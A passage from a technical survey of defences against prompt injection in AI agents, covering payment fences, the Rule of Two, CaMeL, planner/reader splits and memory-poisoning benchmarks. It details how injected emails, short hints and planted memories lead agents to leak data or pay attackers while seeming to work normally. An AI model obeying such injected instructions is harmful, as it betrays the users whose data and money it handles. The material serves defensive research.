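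Narrower restrictions allow more of this work. For the banking agent, a monitor could permit payments only to companies the user already pays. The table compares this rule with the fence and two other rules. The last two rows take Dongol's results on sending mail and apply them to payments.

| Rule for payments | Can the agent pay an honest bill? | What can an injection still cause? |
|---|---|---|
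| Fence at the first untrusted read | No | No payment |
| List of known payees | Yes, if the company is on the list | An extra payment to a listed company |
| One payment per task, to anyone | Yes | A payment to the attacker, if the injected call comes first |
| User approves the exact payment | Yes, after approval | Nothing beyond what the user approved |

Limiting an agent to one payment or message works only if the agent uses it before reading untrusted text. In Dongol's example, an assistant sends Alice's calendar and then opens a stranger's email, when it has no messages left. If it opens the email first, the stranger's instructions may use up the single message before the assistant sends the calendar.

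The list of payees protects the user because the monitor compares each payment with something the attacker can't change. The same kind of comparison helps with identity checks. For example, a support assistant might give order details to customers who quote a valid name and zip code. If the model judges whether an email contains them, a stranger can write "you have verified me" and may receive the details. Blocking replies would stop the stranger, but also every honest customer. It is better to have the model extract the name and zip code from the email and ordinary code compare them with the record.

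Letting a model do the checking is dangerous. In an online game called Tensor Trust, players wrote prompts that were supposed to grant access only to someone who knew a secret code, but the text "[correct password]" got past 43 of these prompts. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* selected the 43 as examples, so the number doesn't measure how common the weakness is.

Narrow rules tend to leave small gaps. Suppose an agent may fetch only one harmless web page, a newsletter. An injection can tell it to fetch that page if a private value is 0 and to try a forbidden address otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the newsletter request arrives then learns whether the value is 0. A fence is therefore better when the task needs no outgoing tool after the reading, as with a summary. When the task does need one, as with bills, a list or an exact approval lets the agent finish the work but provides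 less protection.

### What the theorem leaves out

Many agents have no fixed plan and choose each call after reading everything in their context, including the untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Withdrawing tools still helps, because the monitor refuses calls to those tools whatever led the agent to request them. But without a plan, nothing specifies which calls to the remaining tools belong to the user's task, so misuse of those tools is undefined.

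The theorem also assumes that the attacker fixes in advance when the model will obey. Dongol leaves to future work models that react to refusals or use private data to decide whether to obey. The theorem also doesn't cover tools whose answers depend on the request. For example, if the attacker runs a search engine, the search terms may already contain private data, and the attacker can choose the results after seeing those terms.

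An injection may also leak data without making a call of its own. Suppose an assistant knows a secret, and its plan is to read a stranger's email and send the text back. The fence can't block sending, because the plan needs it. The injection makes the agent run a short program that replaces the stored email text with the secret. The program makes no call, so the monitor has nothing to refuse, and the planned send then delivers the secret to the stranger.

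Dongol shows that the runtime can prevent this by running injected programs in a sandbox and discarding whatever they write. The fence must then cover further untrusted reads as well as calls. Otherwise, a program could read one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on the secret, and the attacker could see which one in the server's log.

Under relative security, removing a tool can also make an agent fail the test even though it leaks nothing new. Suppose the plan sends a piece of data to the stranger on purpose, and an injection makes the agent leak the same data through a web address. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals that data too. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the data, but the agent still leaks it through the web request and fails. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a tool always makes the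 agent safer in Dongol's sense, and has to check the whole set of tools.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Dongol's email summarizer leaks data when it has both an inbox reader and a tool for fetching web pages. It is secure with only the inbox reader, because it can't send anything out, and with only the web tool, because it reads no injections.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the source of the ceiling in the elastic least privilege example, limits such combinations. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.

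Meta's example is an email assistant much like Alice's that receives a spam message with instructions to collect private mail and forward it. The developer can remove any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input. It could run in a test environment that contains nothing private, which removes sensitive access. Or it could write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft, which removes its power to communicate freely. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision, for instance by a person who approves its actions.

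A fence always removes the ability to act, whereas the Rule of Two lets the developer choose what to remove. Under the rule, a research agent with no private data can read web pages and fill in forms, which a fence would forbid. An injection could still make that agent submit unwanted forms. The rule allows some such harm because it is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

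An agent can also move between permitted combinations within a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data. It then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate.

Meta doesn't detail how to do this safely. One danger in Dongol's middle position is that the agent reads untrusted text while it can still communicate, so any private data it already has can leak before the switch. The session therefore has to start without private data, including in the user's request. The agent also has to lose its power to change the internal systems, because an injection could otherwise damage them without sending anything out. It must not regain either power while the web pages are still in its context.

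Meta published no measurements with the rule. It warned that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### FIDES and labels on individual messages

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, whereas FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, labels each message and tool result. According to Dongol, the labels record how trustworthy and how confidential the content is, and FIDES checks them against a policy before each tool call. One policy allows a call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted input.

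Alice's request to her assistant would carry a trusted label, and the stranger's email an untrusted one. If the model reads both in the same context, the email may influence any tool call the model proposes, so under this policy FIDES would block the reply to Bob. Dongol's fence is the same policy with one label for the entire context.

Dongol also compares relative security with the confidentiality rule that FIDES enforces, but each allows some systems that the other rules out. The calendar assistant, for example, passes Dongol's test but violates a rule against releasing any private data, even when the meeting request is genuine.

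A label check can also miss a leak. Suppose a program asks a model a question about an email and sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. An injection makes the answer depend on Alice's private notes. Neither digit is labeled private, so both pass the check, but the stranger still learns something about the notes. This agent does not satisfy relative security.

Labels on individual messages can preserve more of the agent's work than a fence can, but only if the runtime keeps untrusted messages out of the context in which the model chooses its tool calls.

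## Splitting an agent into a planner and a restricted reader

A runtime can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses tool calls by splitting the agent into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner can call tools, and only the reader, which has no tools, sees untrusted text. Neither model's privileges change during the session, so nobody has to decide when to withdraw or return a tool.

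This split would let Alice's assistant reply to Bob. A fence turns off sending because the model that sends has also read the stranger's message. If only the reader has read that message, the planner's context is still free of the stranger's text when Alice asks for the reply.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division and added a third part, the controller. The controller is ordinary software that executes tool calls and stores untrusted text where the planner can't see it. To summarize Alice's latest email, the parts would work as follows:

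1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner requests a summary of VAR1, and the controller passes the actual email to the reader.
3. The reader writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
4. The planner requests that Alice see VAR2, and the controller displays the text.

An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary but can't cause a tool call, because the reader has no tools and the planner receives only two names.

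Alice still sees the summary, which might persuade her to paste private data into an attacker's website. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner.

### One task in CaMeL

Under this pattern, an agent can follow the steps the user requested and still use a value chosen by an attacker. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob a document, and the reader has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address. The planner sees only a variable name, so it doesn't detect the change and sends the document to the attacker.

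Researchers at Google DeepMind described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system named CaMeL to close it. CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program before either model reads anything untrusted (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter, which is again ordinary code, runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but the labels are not the unforgeable references that Hardy recommended.

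Suppose Alice asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The plan has three lines:

| Line of the plan | What the interpreter does | Label or check |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Calls the mail tool and stores the result | The email is untrusted |
| Have the reader find Bob's address in it | Accepts only text in the form of an email address | The address is untrusted, because it derives from the email |
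| Send the reminder to that address | Applies the policy for sending mail before it calls the tool | Allowed if Alice's policy trusts this address, otherwise Alice has to approve |

If the email contains an instruction to give a different address, the reader may follow it. The Dual LLM pattern would then send the reminder to the attacker, whereas CaMeL would hold it until Alice has seen the unfamiliar address. The injection also can't add a fourth line to the program, because the planner finished writing it before the email was opened.

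Elastic least privilege marks a whole session once it has accessed sensitive data. CaMeL labels each value instead, so one private document doesn't restrict everything that follows. Splitting the agent also improves privacy, since the company that runs the planner never receives Alice's mail and the reader can be a smaller model on her own computer.

Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly for this reason and partly because users tire of approving exceptions.

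### How much work CaMeL still completes

The paper also says that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, by which it means security. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, and with some models far fewer. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) says the paper reported a completion rate of about 35% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their own run, Hu, Jacob and colleagues cut the planner's retry limit from ten to three, and CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks, against 61.9% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes another run of the released code, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks. Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and they had no particular reason to tune CaMeL well.

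Newer models lose much less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates to several specialized ones. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Multi-CaMeL is the paper's extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
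|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, on the 45 tasks it did not refuse | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Most of the losses came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool after reading a result, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write a branch for that call in advance. A stronger model covers more of these cases. The planner also has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool's description.

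These figures come from tests with no security policies, so they reflect the penalty for fixing the plan in advance but not any further penalty from blocked calls or approval prompts.

Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and stronger ones have worked against every frontier model in a large public competition.

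The remaining 0.2% came from text that one agent handled as data and the next read as instructions. In a staged example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never shows the summary to its own planner, but it pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner reads the whole request as the user's instructions and adds a step to email the data. The attack works even though every agent uses CaMeL correctly. Multi-CaMeL gives each request a separate field for data, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

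### What may pass from the reader to the planner

Splitting the agent is easier than deciding what the reader may pass to the planner. The planner can't adjust to what the text contains if it receives nothing from the reader, but if the reader passes along ordinary prose, that prose may include instructions injected into the text.

An opaque variable such as VAR2 hides the text from the planner, so the planner can't obey instructions in it. This works for summarizing an email or forwarding a report, where the planner can move the text without understanding it. It fails when the task is to fix a bug that a stranger has reported on GitHub, because the planner can't learn which bug to fix. When Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, an undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and a split agent with no messages from reader to planner fixed none.

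Willison had already allowed one exception in 2023, for a reader that only chooses from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. In another design Willison has described, a separate reader examines each file and answers only whether it is one of this month's invoices. The agent then sends the matching files to the accounting department.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The reader may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these has room for an instruction. The developer also has to keep lists of returned values short, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

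Their calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. The reader converts the other person's message into a list of one-hour slots, and the planner compares the slots with the user's calendar. The meeting's description goes into the calendar as an opaque variable. With GPT-4o, this agent scheduled 91% of meetings correctly, about the same as an undefended one, and the share of conversations that leaked private calendar entries fell from 63% to zero.

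Bug reports are harder to fit into types. The reader returns the kind of bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and the relevant lines. A second model, which hasn't read the report, uses these to draft three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one, but can return only its number. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 98.9% to zero, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. The reader's output leaves out the reporter's explanation of what the program should have done, which has no obvious type.

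*Twin Agent*, from July 2026, lets the reader send the planner short prose hints. This reader, the Explore Agent, follows everything the planner has done so far and suggests the next step in at most 100 characters in the programming tests and 200 in AgentDojo. Hu and colleagues reason that the planner needs only what it doesn't already know, and that an attack on a recent model usually takes a long text. A detector also checks each hint for injections. With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded.

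One hundred characters are still enough for a command to delete a file, so Hu and colleagues tested an attack designed for their system. They used a program to search for short malicious hints, then added an instruction to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one word for word. In a separate check, the agent copied the hints every time. In the full test, the detector let at least one hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the planner carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

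When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded, so they attribute the defense's earlier failures to chance. An attacker who can file unlimited bug reports could still keep trying until one succeeds. The researchers state that the design has no formal guarantee, and it costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

| What the planner receives | A task it can do | A task it can't do |
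|---|---|---|
| The name of a variable | Summarize a stranger's email for Alice | Fix the bug described in a stranger's report |
| Numbers and choices from a list | Agree on a meeting time | Follow written instructions the developer did not foresee |
| A hint of up to 100 characters | Fix a bug over many steps | Take in a long, exact command in one step |

### Letting the user decide

Prompt Flow Integrity, which Kim and colleagues built in 2025, adds a way for ordinary text to reach the planner if the user consents. Otherwise, the planner sees only an identifier such as #DATA0. The reader starts with a fresh context for each question and uses a separate access token. It may have a few harmless tools, such as web search, but it can't open private files or send mail.

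If a user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, the planner needs the guide's text to plan its next steps, so it requests the text as instructions. The runtime shows the user the text and its source, and adds the text to the planner's context only if the user trusts it. The runtime also alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged call, for example when the agent is about to email a summary of a web page.

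On a modified AgentDojo, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks with no successful attack, compared with 12.4% for an undefended agent. It raised 1.49 alerts per task and would have raised 4.11 if it had asked before every tool call. It took 63% longer and cost 88% more.

Kim and colleagues report that no attack succeeded, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever it triggered an alert. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so real users would probably let some of these attacks through. Once the user approves the installation guide, the planner has both the stranger's text and all its tools from then on, as an unsplit agent would.

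### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro tried to measure how much protection comes from splitting the agent and how much from the format of the messages between the two parts. One agent, the reader, opens the email and can only store a summary. A second agent, the actor, can send mail and sees the summary but not the email. The summary is either free text or a structured record with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

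Their attacks came from a public contest run by Microsoft. They took 22,899 different attacks that had worked there and tried them on a single OpenClaw agent that used the model gpt-5-mini. Only 649, or 2.83%, succeeded. They then tried those 649 on the other designs:

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 (100%) |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 (14.18%) |
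| Reader and actor with free text | 2 (0.31%) |
| Reader and actor with structured messages | 0 |

The 100% follows from the selection, because the pool contains only attacks that succeeded against this agent. If some of them succeeded partly by luck, a second run of the same agent would also have stopped a few, but Cheng and Tsao don't report one. The comparison between 92 and 2 is more reliable, since neither design influenced which attacks went into the pool. It is good evidence that the split matters more than the format. The drop from 2 to 0 is too small to attribute to structured messages, since even zero successes in 649 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%.

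No attacker adapted to the split. The contestants wrote their injections for assistants that both read and sent mail, so the injections never had to pass through a summary and then influence a second model. Even so, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries, and the filter that looked for it only recorded what it found. Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural, which is true for the reader because it cannot send mail. But the actor can, and it often received some of the attacker's content, so in those cases the defence depended on the actor not acting on that content.

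Tests with fixed attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites an injection, knowing only whether the last version worked. One injection detector stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Defences that restrict an agent's actions generally held up better. The split would therefore probably still help against an attacker who knew about it, but it probably wouldn't stop every attack. Cheng and Tsao also didn't measure whether the split assistant could still do its ordinary work.

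### False values and planned branches

An attacker who can't change the plan can still supply false values for it. CaMeL's policies can catch a false recipient or payee, but not a value that nobody can check in advance, such as the date of a meeting. Typed values have the same limit. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent whose reader scores each product review from 0 to 10, and whose planner sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. When there are many reviews, one malicious review can hardly move the median, but a seller can still shift it by posting enough fake ones. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

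False values can also select which branch of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The reader then reports a notice, the agent follows the plan and clicks to close it, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

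A policy is little help here because the same click might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tested two checks that they describe as probabilistic: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and consulting a second model. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard set of computer tasks.

### When the text determines the next step

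For some requests, the steps depend on text the agent has to read. Alice might ask her assistant to do whatever Bob requests in an email. CaMeL's planner can't write a program for this because it can't see the email. FIDES lets its planner choose one tool call at a time but hides the results from it, and Foerster and colleagues point out that FIDES also has trouble with this kind of task.

As partial remedies, the planner can prepare branches for likely requests, a developer can define types for those requests, and a system like Prompt Flow Integrity can show Alice the email and let her decide. Hints handle such tasks with the least preparation, but without the guarantee.

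Failing at some of these tasks may be acceptable. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content. If a stranger's email alone determines what an agent may do, no one can check the result against a separate request from the user. Failure is harder to defend in cases like the bug reports, where the user has named the job and the agent lacks only the details.

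### How the design compares with OpenSSH

Jacob and colleagues trace the split back to OpenSSH's privilege separation. The designs correspond closely in some respects:

| | OpenSSH | Planner and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to strangers | The unprivileged child process | The reader |
| Holds the privileges | The monitor | The planner, through a controller or interpreter |
| Starts a request | The child | The planner |
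| Returns from the exposed part | Messages in a fixed format | A variable name, a typed value or prose |
| End of the exposed part | The child exits after login | In Prompt Flow Integrity, each question gets a new reader |
| Lost functions | None | Tasks that depend on details the planner can't see |

A split agent has an advantage over OpenSSH because the planner sends the requests and the reader only answers them. OpenSSH's monitor has to accept requests from a process that an attacker may control, whereas the reader can't choose when it is asked or what it is asked about.

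OpenSSH can check answers better than a planner can, because its monitor can compare a password with the system's own records. A planner usually has no record of what a document says except the reader's report. If the reader reports a false address, only a policy or a person can catch it.

The monitor is also a fixed program. A hijacked child can exploit a bug in it by sending a malformed message, but programmers can find and fix that bug. A well-formed message cannot make the monitor grant a request that its rules forbid. A planner that receives a free-text answer, however, can follow an instruction in that answer even when every component works as its developers intended.

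Opaque variables and typed values prevent this by leaving nothing in the answer for the planner to obey, while short hints only make it less likely. Anything else the planner reads needs the same care, including notes that an earlier session saved from the reader's answers.

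## Stored memory: injections that outlast the restriction

Discarding an agent's context removes a stranger's message only if the agent has saved nothing from that message. Many agents keep notes about the user, summaries of past sessions, working files and lists of scheduled tasks, and their runtimes automatically load some of these into each new session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) found 31 such files and stores across three open-source agent frameworks. The agents could write to all of them with their normal permissions.

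Suppose Alice's assistant reads the stranger's email while sending is off. The model can't send anything, but it saves a note that Bob has a new address. The session ends and the runtime discards the context. The next morning, a new session starts with sending on, and the runtime loads the note. The assistant now has both information from the stranger's email and the tool to act on it.

A fence would have prevented this by withdrawing the note-taking tool as well. But a designer who thinks only about outgoing messages may leave note-taking on. Some runtimes also summarize sessions automatically, so there is no tool call for the monitor to refuse.

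An injection saved to memory can look more trustworthy than the original text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that condenses outside text into a memory can drop the source and the suspicious wording but keep the part that triggers an action.

### XSPI-Bench

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XSPI-Bench, a benchmark that measures each stage of such an attack. The researchers ran each of its 486 cases, set in online shopping, travel and finance, three times on five models. In the first session, the agent receives an adversarial request and may save something from it. The researchers then discard the conversation, keep the agent's stored files and memory, and start a new session with an innocent request.

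| Stage | Success rate | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the attacker's content to storage | 77.4% | The model refuses |
| The stored content re-enters a later context | 86.3% of what the agent wrote | The agent doesn't search its memory |
| The content changes the agent's behaviour as the attacker wanted | 64.6% of what re-entered | The model keeps to its existing criteria |
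| All three stages | 41.9% | |

Planting false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, attempts to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model readily accepts a stored fact as background, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the model already uses. A false address for Bob would be a planted fact, so Alice is exposed to the kind of injection that succeeded most often.

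Where content is stored also matters. Content in files that the runtime always loads re-entered every time, while content that the agent had to search for re-entered about half the time.

Models failed at different stages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, stored 85% to 96% of the attackers' content, depending on the setting, but the full attack succeeded in at most 28% of cases. GLM-5.1 stored only 37% to 57%, but acted on most of what it later retrieved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored nearly everything, and the attack succeeded in 53% to 74% of cases.

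Four widely used injection detectors caught at most 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and at most 36.2% when the stored text returned. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

### Attacks inside ordinary work

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after an agent stores a planted rule. They ran 288 cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the first session, they removed the text containing the rule and gave the agent a legitimate task in a new session.

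When the rule had come from outside content, the agents followed it in 59% to 76% of cases. Averaged over the four combinations, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour in 55.71% of cases. In one example, the agent wrote a complete expense summary but named the wrong company as the recipient of the money. A monitor that checks for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss such cases.

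The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of model. With the same model, OpenClaw followed planted rules 12.5 to 17 percentage points more often than Claude Code, while changing the model within either agent shifted the rate by at most about 3 points. The two agents carry over different kinds of state, so memory alone may not explain the gap.

Waiting didn't solve the problem. In a separate test on Claude Code, Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated sessions between the attack and the task. Among cases where the agent had initially kept the rule, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

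These rates don't show how often an agent would save a planted rule in normal use. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the agent could get a second prompt if it hadn't saved one.

### Storing an instruction without acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) uses four sessions to separate storing an injection from acting on it. In the first session, the agent finds a document planted to get outgoing email copied to an outside address. The next two sessions are unrelated, and in the fourth the user asks for a project email. The study first appeared in May 2026, and in October Leong fixed a bug in the memory tool that had made the hosted models look safer, then retested them.

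Of 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 7 leaked the email in at least 9 of 10 runs, and 11 more leaked it in some. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 leaked it in 1 of 10 runs, GPT-5.1 in all 10 and GPT-5.4 in none of 40. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the instruction. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address only as part of a security warning.

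The result for GPT-5.4 was misleading, however. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news, so the model never sent any email. Leong then supplied the news and asked three models to draft and send the message:

| Model | Leaks when asked for a draft | Leaks when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

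A developer therefore can't confirm that an agent's memory is clean by watching it behave well for a few sessions, because a task that triggers a leak may not have come up yet. The wording of the memory was a better guide to whether the agent would leak. In the second test, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved a plain instruction to forward mail. They leaked in none of the other 23, where the memory contained a warning, a request for verification or no record of the address.

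### When each defence acts

The simplest defence is to remind the model not to save or follow rules from outside. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that such a reminder reduced writing to memory but gave little protection once the memory already contained malicious instructions. Three designs from 2026 instead put the restriction outside the model:

| | RTW-A (May) | ClawMMU (October) | PerMIT (October) |
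|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent saves | Locks core configuration and holds new memories apart until they pass a check | Gives each memory the lowest authority of its sources | Marks outside text as untrusted |
| When a memory returns | Refuses tainted files while high-risk tools are on | Checks whether the owner has revoked a source | Gives the planner a name in place of the text |
| When the agent acts | Limits tools after an untrusted read | Checks the source of each important value | Requires confirmation of the exact text |
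| Reported results | Blocked every demonstrated attack, with no figures for cost | None, because nobody has built it yet | No successful attacks, or up to 10% if the gate accepts everything |

### RTW-A: keeping tainted files and powerful tools apart

Zha and Wang studied injections that spread from agent to agent through stored files. In these attacks, an agent writes tainted text to a file, later reads the file back, and then takes a high-risk action such as sending a message or running a command. The agent has permission for each step, so checking the steps separately doesn't reveal the attack. Their defence, RTW-A, interrupts the sequence with four rules:

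1. The agent can't change the files that define its identity and core policies. Only a trusted update from outside, such as one signed by an administrator, can do so.
2. The runtime refuses to load a tainted file into the context while high-risk tools are on. An ordinary program may still check the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.
3. New memories go into a separate store that the runtime doesn't load automatically. A memory moves to the trusted store only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions for the future do not fit the format.
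4. After an unavoidable untrusted read, such as a new email, the model may still summarize or classify text, but the runtime refuses high-risk actions or requires approval. The tools return only after a context reset, or after something outside the model has cleared the content.

The second rule protects against injections in stored memory, which survive a context reset. In Alice's case, the reset restores sending, but the note about Bob's address keeps its tainted label, so the runtime can load the note or enable sending, but not both at once.

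Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence if the runtime controls every relevant read and action and labels persist between sessions. They also assume that the runtime refuses high-risk actions after an untrusted read, so the proof doesn't cover runtimes that let a person approve those actions instead. In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They say that ordinary work continued, but don't report how many tasks the agent completed or how much the checks slowed it down.

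### ClawMMU: labels that survive rewriting and restoring

Under RTW-A, Alice's assistant can't read the tainted note while it has the sending tool. ClawMMU lets it read the note with the tool available, but checks where the values in a tool call came from. In ClawMMU, Hu and colleagues apply the low-water mark to memory, so anything derived from several sources gets the lowest authority among them. The model counts as a source with the lowest authority, because an injection can influence what it writes. A summary of a stranger's text therefore has no more authority than the text itself, unless the owner raises it.

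The owner may discover much later that a source was malicious, when copies and summaries of it are scattered through the agent's memory. ClawMMU handles this with a counter for each source. For a forged invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The agent summarizes the invoice. The invoice's counter is at 0, and the summary records that number.
2. The owner discovers the forgery and revokes the invoice, which raises the counter to 1.
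3. The agent retrieves the summary. The runtime compares the recorded 0 with the current 1 and stops trusting the summary's stored label.
4. Somebody restores the agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the revocation. The old summary comes back, but the current counters are stored outside the checkpoint, so the invoice's is still at 1 and the summary stays invalid.

If the agent had tried before the revocation to pay the account on the invoice, the runtime would have traced the payee to an untrusted source and blocked the payment unless the owner approved it.

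These checks protect the values in a call but not the decision to make the call. A model under an attacker's influence can still choose the wrong action or the wrong trusted value. Hu and colleagues also don't guarantee that readable data stays confidential, and they leave open how to deal with actions the agent took before a revocation.

### PerMIT: confirming the exact text

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the split between a planner and a reader to stored memory. The planner receives only names for what the reader finds in untrusted memories until a person or another model confirms the exact text at a gate. The gate shows the text, its source and the user's original instruction.

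Computer-checked proofs show that untrusted memory can influence the planner only through what the gate displays and what the approver decides. The proofs assume that the labels are correct and the displays are accurate, and they treat anything the approver accepts as trusted.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four models on *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), in which an email plants a memory that becomes active when the user later discusses a sensitive topic, such as health or money. They also measured how well the agent performed seven kinds of useful memory task.

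| Who decides at the gate | Successful attacks | Average score on useful tasks, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so everything passes | 0–10% | 89–97% |
| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 89–97% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 83–93% |
| A small separate model | 0% | 71–87% |

Undefended agents with a searchable memory scored 68% to 99%, and attacks on them succeeded in 0% to 80% of cases. PerMIT searches memory differently, so better searching may explain some of its good scores. Jiang and colleagues also did not test attacks adapted to the models at the gate.

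In PerMIT, once Alice has confirmed an address for the mail tool, the planner can use that address with that tool in any later task without asking her. This approval is far narrower than allowing all email, but it still covers tasks Alice didn't have in mind when she gave it.

### What permanent distrust costs

A permanent label makes memory less useful, because much of what an agent needs to remember comes from other people. For example, an email giving a supplier's new bank account may be genuine.

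*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured this harm in November 2026 with six current models and a simulated office assistant that worked through 60 sessions. Without a defence, between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 93% (Llama 4 Maverick) of planted memories led to a wrong action. When the runtime labelled untrusted memories but enforced nothing, four models almost never acted on them, but GPT-6.1 Terra still did in 15% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 67%. With enforcement, attacks succeeded only if the simulated user approved a bad request.

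In runs without an attacker, the agent had completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. The enforced defence reduced this to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the runtime treated the fact as the user's own. Untrusted memories also expired after 20 sessions, which removed genuine facts along with planted ones.

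Inherited labels can make the user's own words untrusted. In the version without enforcement, the runtime merged memories about the same topic, and the result took the lowest trust and the earliest expiry date of its parts. If a user's answer to a question was merged with an old email, the user could get the same question again later. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of requests completed without involving the user fell from 100% to 70%. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted memories with untrusted ones.

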